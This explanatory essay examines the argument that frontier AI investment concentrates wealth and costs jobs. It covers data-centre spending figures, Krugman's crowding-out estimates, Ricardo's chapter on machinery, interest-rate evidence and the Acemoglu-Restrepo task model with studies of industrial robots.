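# Wealth concentration and job loss as arguments against investment in frontier AI

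## The argument and its parts

Frontier AI investment is spending on the most capable AI models and on the data centres, chips and power used to train and run them. Most of the money comes from a few American hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres), such as Alphabet, Google's owner, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Critics argue that the spending enriches these companies' owners and takes work away from the middle class, and some want governments to slow or stop it. Other economists expect AI to raise living standards widely, or accept that it will do harm but would rather tax those who gain from it than hold back the technology.

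### How large the spending is

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together put more than $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, over four times their 2020 total of about $97 billion, with more than $800 billion projected for 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists 2026 plans by company, taken from earnings reports and calls: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The total is up to $828 billion, not far below the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence. These figures somewhat overstate spending on AI because they include other capital projects, such as Amazon's warehouses. In the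 third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital than their operations brought in, which is why the companies have begun to borrow heavily.

Future commitments are larger still, totalling more than $3 trillion for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion of this is future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is other orders, a few of them unrelated to data centres. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion. A July count came to about $2.4 trillion, but part of the increase since then comes from adding Oracle, which the earlier count left out. Adding the $3 trillion to the annual figures would count some spending twice, because capital spending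 in coming years will pay off some of the same commitments.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that investment will total about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. The projection assumes that developers finish most of what they now plan.

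### The six premises

Set out step by step, the case against this investment runs as follows:

1. AI spending diverts capital from uses that would employ more people.
2. AI takes over tasks that people did, above all in middle-class office work.
3. Income moves from wages to capital, meaning produced assets such as buildings, machines, chips and software.
4. That capital belongs to a few people.
5. The gains from AI do not make up for these losses.
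6. Governments should therefore limit the investment.

Strictly speaking, the sixth is the conclusion, but it needs its own support, so it is easier to treat it as another step that could fail.

### Some basic concepts

If a bakery earns $100 an hour after paying for flour and power, and its four workers each get $15 an hour, $60 goes to labour and $40 to the owner of the ovens and the building. The labour share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is $25. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 percent historically.

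Now the owner buys a machine. If the same four workers then produce $150 an hour, productivity rises to $37.50 and the labour share falls to 40 percent, but nobody's pay changes. If the bakery still earns $100 an hour but needs only two workers, productivity doubles to $50, the labour share falls to 30 percent, and two people lose their jobs. So neither a rise in productivity nor a fall in the labour share proves by itself that workers are worse off. Both calculations also ignore what the machine cost. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, accounts for this because it rises only when output grows by more than the extra workers and machines would explain.

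Income is what a person receives over a year, while wealth is what they own at a given time, minus their debts. A young surgeon with a high income has negative wealth if her student loans exceed the value of what she owns. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth.

The usual measure of how unequally people share either one is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). For n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ and an average income of m, the formula is

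G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m),

where the sum runs over every i and every j. If four people earn $20,000 and a fifth earns $120,000, the coefficient is 0.4. If four own nothing and the fifth owns everything, it is 0.8, and the same pattern in a large population would bring it close to 1. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth, so these little groups of five are not far from the real country.

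How far income shifts towards capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms replace labour with capital when their relative prices change. Suppose machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to wages. If firms respond by using only 5 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and their spending on machines falls relative to wages. If they use 20 percent more, the elasticity is about 2, and that spending rises. Cheaper machines therefore shift spending towards capital only when the elasticity is above 1. Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain why it might be lower. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, they become cheaper and the labour needed to use them becomes more valuable. Robots that can work without people would remove that protection for wages.

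Every claim about what AI spending has done also needs a comparison with what would have happened without it. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The commentator Matthew Yglesias argues that subtracting this share to estimate growth without AI misunderstands how a market economy works. If nobody had built the data centres, some of the builders, credit and electricity would have gone to something else. The subtraction also leaves out the effect of share prices on spending. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, notes that hopes for AI push up share prices, and that shareholders who feel richer spend more. Claims about lost jobs need the same comparison, because a data centre with 100 employees has reduced employment only if its money would otherwise have paid for something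 that employed more people.

### Which premises can hold without the others

AI investment can divert capital from other uses (premise 1) even if AI does not work. Wells summarises a February 2026 speech in which the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described several possible futures. Firms might adopt AI widely and displace few workers, adopt it fast and cause heavy job losses, or barely adopt it, so that the investments never pay off. If they barely adopt it, few people lose their jobs to it, but the country has still given up whatever else the money could have built. If they adopt it fast, office workers may lose their jobs even if the spending displaced no other investment.

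Whether AI investment displaces other investment depends on the state of the economy. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, describes the mechanism as crowding out, in which one kind of spending reduces other investment by raising interest rates or using up scarce inputs. This happens only near full employment. He finds no sign of it in the 1990s technology boom, when money from abroad financed much of the investment and spending outside technology also rose.

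Workers can also lose tasks to AI (premise 2) without the labour share falling (premise 3), and the reverse is possible too. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as some important goods and services still need people, a very productive AI could make human work scarcer relative to everything else, and the labour share might even rise. Conversely, if AI spending draws capital away from other industries, wages could fall in jobs that have not been automated.

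Ownership of American wealth is already concentrated (premise 4), regardless of AI. How much this affects incomes depends on how much income capital earns. Trammell and Patel observe that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which barely affects inequality because carrots account for such a small share of national income. And if every citizen owned an equal share of all capital, a shift from wages to profits would make incomes more equal. The worry about AI therefore depends on both concentrated ownership and a growing share of income going to capital.

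The second and fifth premises are in some tension. The more work AI can do well, the more output it should add, so a critic who predicts mass displacement will find it hard to deny that the total gains are large, and has to argue instead that they will not reach the people who lose out. A critic who expects small gains has less trouble with the fifth premise. Firms could still replace many people in that case, but the critic must explain why they would do so with machines that add so little.

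Someone could accept the first five premises and still oppose a limit on investment, because a tax on capital, or public ownership of part of it, might deal with the same harms at a lower cost. People who reject all five premises may also want a limit for other reasons, such as protecting the environment or fear of what AI systems might do.

### Who holds which view

Paul Krugman, the economist and Nobel laureate, is the best-known advocate of the first premise. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), he calculates that the capital going into data centres will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have employed elsewhere. He expects this to lower wages and weaken workers' bargaining power rather than leave ten million people unemployed, so his argument concerns the labour share more than layoffs. In June he was still sceptical that AI would do labour much harm.

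Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argues mainly from job loss and billionaire wealth. His October 2025 report, which his Senate office announced in *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Its remedies were mostly ways to share the proceeds, such as a 32-hour week without loss of pay, profit sharing, and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and none of them capped AI spending. About ten weeks later, as Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, he called for a national halt to data-centre construction, probably the first member of Congress to do so. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose one. By then he had added other reasons. In a February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium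 On Data Center Construction*, he cited land, water and electricity prices, and when his office announced the bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, it gave the safety of humanity as the purpose. His support for a limit therefore does not depend only on the economic argument.

Trammell and Patel write about a later world of full automation, in which machines can do practically all work at least as well and as cheaply as people. They argue that nearly all income would then go to capital, and that without a highly progressive global tax, almost everything would end up with whoever was richest at the start, or their heirs. They do not predict when this world will arrive, and the remedy they discuss is the tax.

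Congress has heard from both sides. Sarah Myers West, who helps to lead the AI Now Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that the AI industry endangers the wider economy whether or not there is a bubble (AI Now Institute, 2026). At the same hearing Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, reviewed the trials and surveys of AI at work. In July Palagashvili (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, told a Senate labour subcommittee that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. This testimony challenges the second premise as a description of the present, but it does not settle whether such losses will come later.

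The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who is prominent among those expecting broad gains, told Wells that AI creates the potential for "massive productivity gains and a lot more wealth". But he is also concerned about the people who lose out, and said in the same interview that people should "worry a lot" because the United States had handled the disruptions of globalisation badly. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, is much less hopeful about the size of the gains. He wrote in 2024 that very large gains are hard to derive from the tasks current models are meant to perform.

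### The statement "We Must Act Now"

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu nevertheless both signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) in July 2026. Brynjolfsson organised the text with the economists Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek and with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. According to the press release, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by the time it was released on 13 July. Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

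The signatories are unusually varied. The Decoder lists Joseph Stiglitz, Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) adds Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the political right, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and people with government experience such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (Fortune, 2026), so the list includes employees of the companies that critics want to restrain.

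The text is four sentences long. The signatories write that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare by studying the economics of such a change and building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people. They do not propose capping or pausing investment, and they do not mention the concentration of wealth. That subject comes up only in remarks that accompanied the release, where Agrawal said it is "not predetermined" whether AI raises living standards broadly or severely concentrates wealth.

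The wording was general enough for people to sign for different reasons. Acemoglu wants a change of direction because he regards the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as a plan to push people out of meaningful work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for democratic choices in place of market forces that might leave most citizens behind, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to the whole idea. Axios reported that he wrote on X that he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. He argues that governments would be acting before they understood the problem, which is a stronger objection to limiting investment than to the research that the signatories also asked for.

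## How data-centre spending can draw capital away from jobs

Krugman argued in October 2026 that data centres lower the demand for labour because they absorb a lot of capital and need very few people to run them. The first premise therefore does not require AI to take over anyone's work.

### From interest rates to wages

The resources for a building boom must come from producing more, consuming less, importing more, or building less of everything else. In a slump, producing more is easy because workers and factories are idle, and Krugman notes that extra spending can then encourage other firms to invest, which economists call crowding in. Near full employment, the effect reverses because companies that want to build must outbid other borrowers for savings. This raises interest rates, and some of those borrowers give up their projects.

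The United States was close to full employment in late 2026. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 197,000 a week over four weeks in the autumn, the lowest since 1969 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*). Inflation excluding food and energy rose to 3.3 percent in October (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

Until recently, the boom put little direct pressure on lenders. Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a talk that uses data up to late 2025, found that companies were still paying for most of it out of profits. Spending profits on chips still uses up savings, because the company cannot pay that cash out to shareholders, who might have lent it to a housebuilder. But borrowing makes the competition for capital more direct, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley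 estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' computing from 2025 to 2028. About 40 percent of the total investment would be debt, mostly private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. Hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money, while outside lenders often cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the buildings and power connections. Some of the money therefore comes from property and infrastructure investors, who could fund other projects instead.

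A higher interest rate does not affect all investment equally. The yearly cost of owning an asset is roughly

c = p(r + d),

where p is its price, r is the interest rate and d is the share of its value that it loses each year. Suppose r rises from 6 to 7 percent. For a chip that loses 20 percent of its value a year, the yearly cost goes from 26 to 27 percent of the price, an increase of about 4 percent. For a house that loses 2 percent a year, it goes from 8 to 9 percent, an increase of more than 12 percent. Krugman gives this as a main reason why dearer credit has not slowed AI spending. The borrowers who drop out are mostly those who wanted to build something durable.

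A factory needs people to run it, but a data centre that takes its place needs hardly any. Employers as a group therefore want fewer workers at the current wage, and wages fall.

Data-centre spending can squeeze other employers through shortages of electricity, memory chips and building crews, as well as through interest rates. A 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 homes, almost around the clock, and Van Nieuwerburgh writes that securing a grid connection can take several years. A manufacturer who needs power in the same area may have to wait or pay more. AI companies have bought so many memory chips that prices have soared, which Krugman says is hurting carmakers and makers of personal computers. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) summarises a note by the Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, who found that gross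 margins on data-centre construction are more than twice those on non-tech projects, so contractors move their people and equipment to data centres. Borrowing from abroad would not relieve these shortages, at least not quickly.

### What a campus employs

Krugman's figures start from Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the power connections $0.4 billion, and the chips, servers and networks $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Once it is running, such a centre typically employs between 50 and 150 people. The average American worker has about $700,000 of fixed assets to work with, so elsewhere the same money would support

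$8.2 billion / $700,000 ≈ 11,700 workers.

A data centre with 100 employees supports less than 1 percent as many.

Krugman's figure of ten million fewer workers is what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate, which applies the comparison to the more than $10 trillion of spending projected through 2032. Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 per worker gives a higher figure of 14.3 million. Counting the data centres' own staff barely changes this, since $10 trillion would buy about 1,220 campuses with fewer than 200,000 employees in total. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft had a lower spending total of $8.2 trillion, based on 200 gigawatts of new capacity, which gives 11.7 million workers.

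Depreciation could account for a gap of this size. Official figures for fixed assets deduct wear and ageing, whereas the $10 trillion adds up eight years of purchases, many of which will be worthless by 2032. If companies spend the money evenly over the eight years and divide it as they would for the campus, $5.6 billion of every $8.2 billion goes on hardware that loses its value at a constant rate over five years, and $2.6 billion on buildings and power connections that last thirty. At the end of 2032 the hardware would be worth about $2.13 trillion and the rest about $2.75 trillion, a total of $4.9 trillion, which would be enough to equip 7 million workers elsewhere.

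Companies have to keep replacing worn-out chips, and each round of replacement uses savings that could have paid for something lasting, so the chips' short lives do not halve the problem. If the $10 trillion had gone into buildings with thirty-year lives instead, about $8.7 trillion of their value would remain at the end of 2032, enough capital for 12.4 million workers. Ten million is between the two results, and is a fair round number if every dollar comes out of other investment and $700,000 is the right amount of capital per job.

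The $700,000 of capital per worker is an average, and the next dollar of investment may have a different effect. Multiplied by roughly 160 million American workers, it comes to about $112 trillion. That is far more than businesses own, so it must include houses and public works such as roads. A developer could spend $8.2 billion on about 20,000 homes at $400,000 each, and those homes would employ almost nobody after construction. This seriously weakens the comparison, because housing is especially sensitive to interest rates. Workers would still lose out if the homes weren't built, but more through higher rents than through lower wages. Even in manufacturing, a firm that invests more will often buy better machines for its existing staff.

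Near full employment, there are also no 11,700 spare people to take the jobs, which is why it makes more sense to look at wages. In the standard textbook model, where firms produce output from capital and labour, the percentage fall in wages is approximately

(capital share / elasticity of substitution) × percentage fall in capital per worker.

The capital that would equip ten million workers is about 6 percent of the total capital stock. With a capital share of one-third, losing it would lower wages by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, and by about 4 percent if it is 0.5. This calculation treats houses like factories and leaves out anything the data centres produce, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. A lasting pay cut of 2 percent would be a real loss, but describing it as "ten million fewer workers" makes it sound much larger.

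Krugman grants that a campus also creates temporary construction jobs and jobs making its hardware and software. Counting these would narrow the gap somewhat, although factories and houses need builders and suppliers too. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, and the Economic Policy Institute talk suggested that imports could easily make up a third or more of the equipment by value. A dollar spent on a campus may therefore support less American work during construction than a dollar spent on an ordinary building.

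Places that get a data centre seem to benefit. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found lasting increases in local employment and in the number of businesses, with the construction effects strongest in the early years. House prices also rose, and electricity prices rose later. These results do not contradict Krugman, because a comparison between places cannot detect a cost that falls on all of them. If AI borrowing raises mortgage rates across the country, borrowers in counties with and without data centres pay the same higher rate, so comparing the counties shows only the local benefit.

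### Ricardo on machinery

Krugman says he is following David Ricardo, the English economist who added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. Ricardo had previously believed that labour-saving machines benefited every class. In the new chapter he said he had been mistaken about workers and used an example to show why.

A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for the food and other necessities that his workers consume during the year. They produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he puts half the workers to work on building a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking out his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to pay workers, down from £13,000. His capital is still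 £20,000, and if the machine keeps earning him £2,000 a year he is no worse off. But he no longer needs the labour that the missing £7,500 used to pay for.

In this example, everyone has a job while the machine is being built, and the job losses come the year after. So high employment during the data-centre boom is not good evidence against Krugman's argument. The example also shows how an investment can make sense for an owner who cares only about his profit, even though it shrinks the country's total output.

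Ricardo also explained why workers might fare better than in his example. He had assumed a sudden change to keep it simple, but thought that in practice inventions arrive gradually and are funded mostly from new savings, rather than from capital that already employs people. A machine that makes goods cheaper also allows its owner to save more, and the owner can use those savings to employ workers again. Ricardo opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

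Modern firms do not pay wages out of a fixed store of provisions, so his numbers should not be applied to the present, but his distinction between new savings and diverted capital is still useful. Krugman's figure of ten million holds only if nearly all the money for data centres is diverted capital.

### How much AI has raised interest rates

Krugman (2026) at first had some doubts about this, writing in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* in late September that analysts he respected were giving quite different accounts. A week later, in *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (2026), he judged that AI's demand for funds was probably the biggest cause of the rise in long-term rates, with the Iran war as a trigger. The rate on a 30-year mortgage had risen from about 6 percent on the eve of the war to almost 7.3 percent, which adds $431 to the monthly payment on a $500,000 loan.

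The chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, partly agrees. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the rate the US government pays to borrow for ten years, reached 5 percent in September. Warsh attributed the rise to a stronger economy, the war, and borrowing by hyperscalers, adding that "the competition for capital is real" (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). He did not mention the federal deficit, which Roytburg says is most bond investors' explanation. The bond manager PIMCO considers the AI effect overstated and attributes most of the rise to the war and to changed expectations of the Fed.

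Some direct evidence comes from the days on which hyperscalers announce new bonds. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study by Leilei Lu and Fan Xia of AMRO, an organisation that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. The study covered 14 bond issues by five companies between January 2023 and October 2026, excluding deals that coincided with major economic news. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 3.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on announcement days than on other days. Most of this was a rise in inflation-adjusted yields, and much of it reflected the extra return that investors want for holding long-term bonds. Both findings are consistent with lenders having a limited appetite for long-term debt.

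If all 14 effects had lasted and accumulated, they would total about half a percentage point over nearly four years. Mortgage rates rose by 1.3 points in about seven months. Lu and Xia say that their sample is small, and they cite research by the Bank for International Settlements that finds such effects short-lived. They also note that investors often anticipate large deals. When that happens, some of the effect comes before the announcement, and the study misses it. The total effect could therefore exceed half a point, but the study gives little reason to blame AI for most of the increase.

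The pressure may also ease. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* argues that AI debt may compete less directly with government bonds from now on. Hyperscaler bonds used to pay almost as little as Treasuries, which made them a close substitute, but investors now treat them more like ordinary corporate debt.

Goldman's estimate is the smallest. Rindels and Mericle calculated in August that AI had raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, and had perhaps reduced other investment by $10 billion as a result. They put AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. If only one dollar in sixty of that displaced other investment, Krugman's ten million would shrink to fewer than 200,000. But the estimate covers only corporate borrowing, so it probably leaves out much of the effect on housing, and it predates September's jump in rates.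 The true figure is likely to be higher, though it would have to be many times higher to support Krugman's conclusion.

### Whether other investment has fallen

Krugman's main evidence is that, as a percentage of GDP, business investment in information processing and software has risen since the start of 2023 while all other investment has fallen. A chart by the financier Steve Rattner shows a similar pattern in construction, with data centres up and housing, offices and factories down.

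The timing fits, but other events in those years may also have reduced investment. According to the Economic Policy Institute talk, business investment outside AI-related categories was already shrinking by late 2025 because of uncertainty over tariffs, deportations, doubts about the Fed's independence, and upward pressure on interest rates from that year's tax law. Long-term rates had not yet jumped, and companies still funded most data centres from profits, so it is hard to blame that early weakness mainly on AI borrowing. Factory building had also been unusually high. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, trace the first wave of AI-related investment after 2022 to chip factories, which federal subsidies had encouraged. Some decline was likely as those projects finished. Offices had also lost tenants to remote work since the pandemic.

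Myers West, a critic of the industry, told senators in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that small businesses were already scaling back their plans for capital spending and that manufacturers would feel the competition for capital acutely. She acknowledged that those manufacturers were also dealing with tariffs.

Figures for the third quarter of 2026 fit Krugman's account better for housing than for business. At annual rates, spending on computers and related equipment grew 37.4 percent while housing investment fell 3.3 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, wrote that data centres had squeezed out home building. Mortgage rates make that plausible, but the two growth rates alone do not prove it. Lichtenberg quotes David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who expects housing starts in 2026 to be the lowest since 2019, but also notes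 that a mortgage rate of 7.32 percent is slightly below the average of the past 50 years.

Spending on industrial equipment rose at a rate of 24.7 percent. Some of this may have been turbines and electrical gear for data centres, but such a rise would be surprising if AI were depriving manufacturers of capital. These breakdowns come from the government's first estimate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised overall growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, partly because investment had been stronger than first estimated. An economy growing that fast is probably meeting part of the demand from AI with extra output.

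Van Nieuwerburgh himself seems to doubt that other investment would have replaced data-centre spending. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. If AI had crowded out an equal amount of other investment, a country without data centres would have built more houses and factories instead and avoided a recession. His remark and Krugman's figure of ten million cannot both be right about the same period, and both could be wrong.

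The 1990s technology boom left other investment intact, although Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that investment in information technology rose about twice as much then, relative to GDP, as AI investment had by mid-2025. Krugman argues that a surge of money from abroad protected other investment, and sees no such surge in the balance of payments now. The federal budget was also in surplus from 1998 to 2001, so the government was repaying debt while technology companies were raising money. Today both are borrowing. Lu and Xia report that in the first three quarters of 2026 the five hyperscalers issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds, and the Treasury raised $800 billion in bonds with maturities of ten years or more.

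More foreign money may now be arriving than Krugman allows. Aviva Investors' *bond voyage* (2026) reports that more than a third of the roughly $170 billion in bonds that hyperscalers had issued by late June were in currencies other than the dollar. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026) describes growing borrowing by American technology companies in the euro area. This evidence is inconclusive, because Americans may have been sending money abroad at the same time. Trade figures are more informative, because a country that imports more than it exports must cover most of the difference by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets. In the first estimate for the third quarter, published more than three weeks after Krugman wrote, trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth, as exports fell and imports, including AI equipment, rose. The estimate covers a single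 quarter, but it suggests that foreigners were financing a larger part of the boom than before.

Some economists would not object to crowding out even if it were complete. American Action Forum's *A Quick Refresher on Markets*, which answers an earlier *New York Times* essay on the same theme, argues that capital goes where investors expect the highest return, and that other borrowers have no right to cheap money. Krugman replies to this view that private investors also make large mistakes, such as Meta's $80 billion spending on its "metaverse" of virtual worlds, and that tax breaks favour data centres. Even a profitable data centre could leave workers worse off, as in Ricardo's example. It could also raise output enough to pay for more investment and jobs later, a possibility that the textbook estimate of a 2 percent pay cut leaves out.

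## How automation removes work and creates it

The second premise concerns what AI does to jobs once the data centres are running. Economists usually analyse this with a task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. In the model, a firm has tasks to do, such as checking an invoice, welding a door or calming an angry customer, and it gives each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A job consists of several tasks, so a machine can take over some and leave the rest to a person.

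### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, place the tasks of an industry on a line from 0 to 1. Machines can do every task below some point θ, and only people can do the tasks above it. Automation moves θ up. A firm will still use a machine only where it saves money, and the saving is

π = 1 − (cost of the task by machine / cost of the task by a person).

If a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten insurance claims an hour, each claim costs $3. Software that processes a claim for $2.70 saves 10% of that cost (π = 0.1), and software that does it for 30 cents saves 90% (π = 0.9).

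People lose the tasks that machines take over. This displacement effect always lowers the labour share in the industry concerned. But automation also cuts costs and prices, so customers can buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. In their 2019 article *Automation and New Tasks*, they emphasised a third effect, reinstatement, which is the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines.

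Suppose an economy spends $1,000 a day on 100 tasks and always divides its spending equally among them. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40, so workers earn $600 and the labour share is 60 percent. Machines then take over ten more tasks, and the labour share falls to 50 percent. Since

average wage = labour share × output / number of workers,

average pay would fall by a sixth if output did not change. For workers to earn $600 again, output has to reach $1,200. With the same number of workers, average wages therefore rise only if output grows by more than 20 percent.

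How hard that is depends on the supply of machines. If machines do the ten tasks 10 percent more cheaply than people did, and firms can get as many machines as they want at the old price, output rises to about $1,226. Workers get half of that, $613, so their wages rise by 2 percent. The owners of the machines get the other $613, up from $400. But this takes 53 percent more capital. If the country cannot add capital and has to spread its existing machines over more tasks, output reaches $1,200 only if machines can do the ten tasks for about 13 percent of what people had cost. Automation is therefore more likely to lower wages when capital is scarce, so the crowding out that Krugman describes matters here too.

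New tasks could also restore the labour share. If people did 25 new tasks on top of their remaining 50, they would do 75 of 125 tasks, which is 60 percent again. They need 25 new tasks to make up for losing ten because machines now do those ten, which still count towards the total.

### "So-so" automation

In the example, the ten tasks cost $100 when people did them. A machine that is 10 percent cheaper saves $10, and one that is 90 percent cheaper saves $90. Both displace people from the same ten tasks, but the cheaper machine frees nine times as much money to spend on other things, some of which people will make. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but saves little. Supermarket self-checkout is a plausible case, since the shopper does much of the cashier's work and the shop saves little.

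Firms will replace workers with machines for even a small saving, because they do not bear the cost of the wages those workers lose. A tax break for equipment can make the switch profitable even when the machine saves nothing before tax. A critic of AI spending can therefore consistently expect AI to displace many workers and produce only small gains.

*The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) describes a future of this kind, in which AI saves some labour but does little to help people do new things. Displaced workers might also end up in less productive jobs, which would reduce the gains for the economy as a whole. Acemoglu expects only modest total gains from AI, so he has particular reason to worry about so-so automation. A critic who expects AI to become extremely capable has less reason to worry about it, at least while people still have other tasks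 to move to.

### What industrial robots did

Industrial robots are a useful test of the model because they weld, paint and assemble without an operator. Their number in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007, adding about one robot per thousand workers in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared outcomes across American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work.

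A simple comparison of places with many and few robots would mislead, because a firm may buy robots for reasons that also affect its hiring. They instead calculated how exposed each zone was, roughly as

exposure = Σ (industry's earlier share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry),

where the sum runs over 19 industries. A zone with a fifth of its workers in an industry that added ten robots per thousand, and no other robots, would have an exposure of 2. To isolate advances in the technology from whatever was happening to American firms, they relied on how fast the same industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States.

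Acemoglu and Restrepo found that from 1990 to 2007, the rise in robots lowered the share of people with jobs in the average zone by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. About six jobs were lost per robot, including some in shops and building firms, which lost business when factory workers had less to spend. The more exposed zones had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and the result does not depend on the car industry, which had the most robots. Some other shock could have hit the same industries in both the United States and Europe, but Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the obvious candidates, including import competition, and none explained the result.

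Their national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. Like the county comparisons of data centres, the comparison of zones misses nationwide effects, in this case cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo added these gains using a model of trade between zones, so the national figures depend on that model. With around 140 million American workers, one robot per thousand is 140,000 robots and, at 3.3 jobs each, about 460,000 lost jobs. That is 0.3 percent of employment, which is a real loss for the places concerned but far from mass unemployment.

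Researchers who found job losses from robots found no such harm from other kinds of capital, including other information technology. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate job losses from AI by applying the rate for robots to AI spending. Some AI will replace people as directly as a welding robot does, and some will be more like the office software that left total employment roughly unchanged.

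### Why studies of firms give different answers

Other research on robots is more favourable. Graetz and Michaels, whose work Acemoglu and Restrepo summarise, compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced low-skilled workers' employment. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment in the German areas most exposed to robots, because new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost. German manufacturers often moved existing workers to other tasks and hired fewer young people.

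Studies of individual firms can even find that robots create jobs. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka reported in *Robots and Firms*, also from 2021, that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by about 10 percent on average, while those that did not lost jobs.

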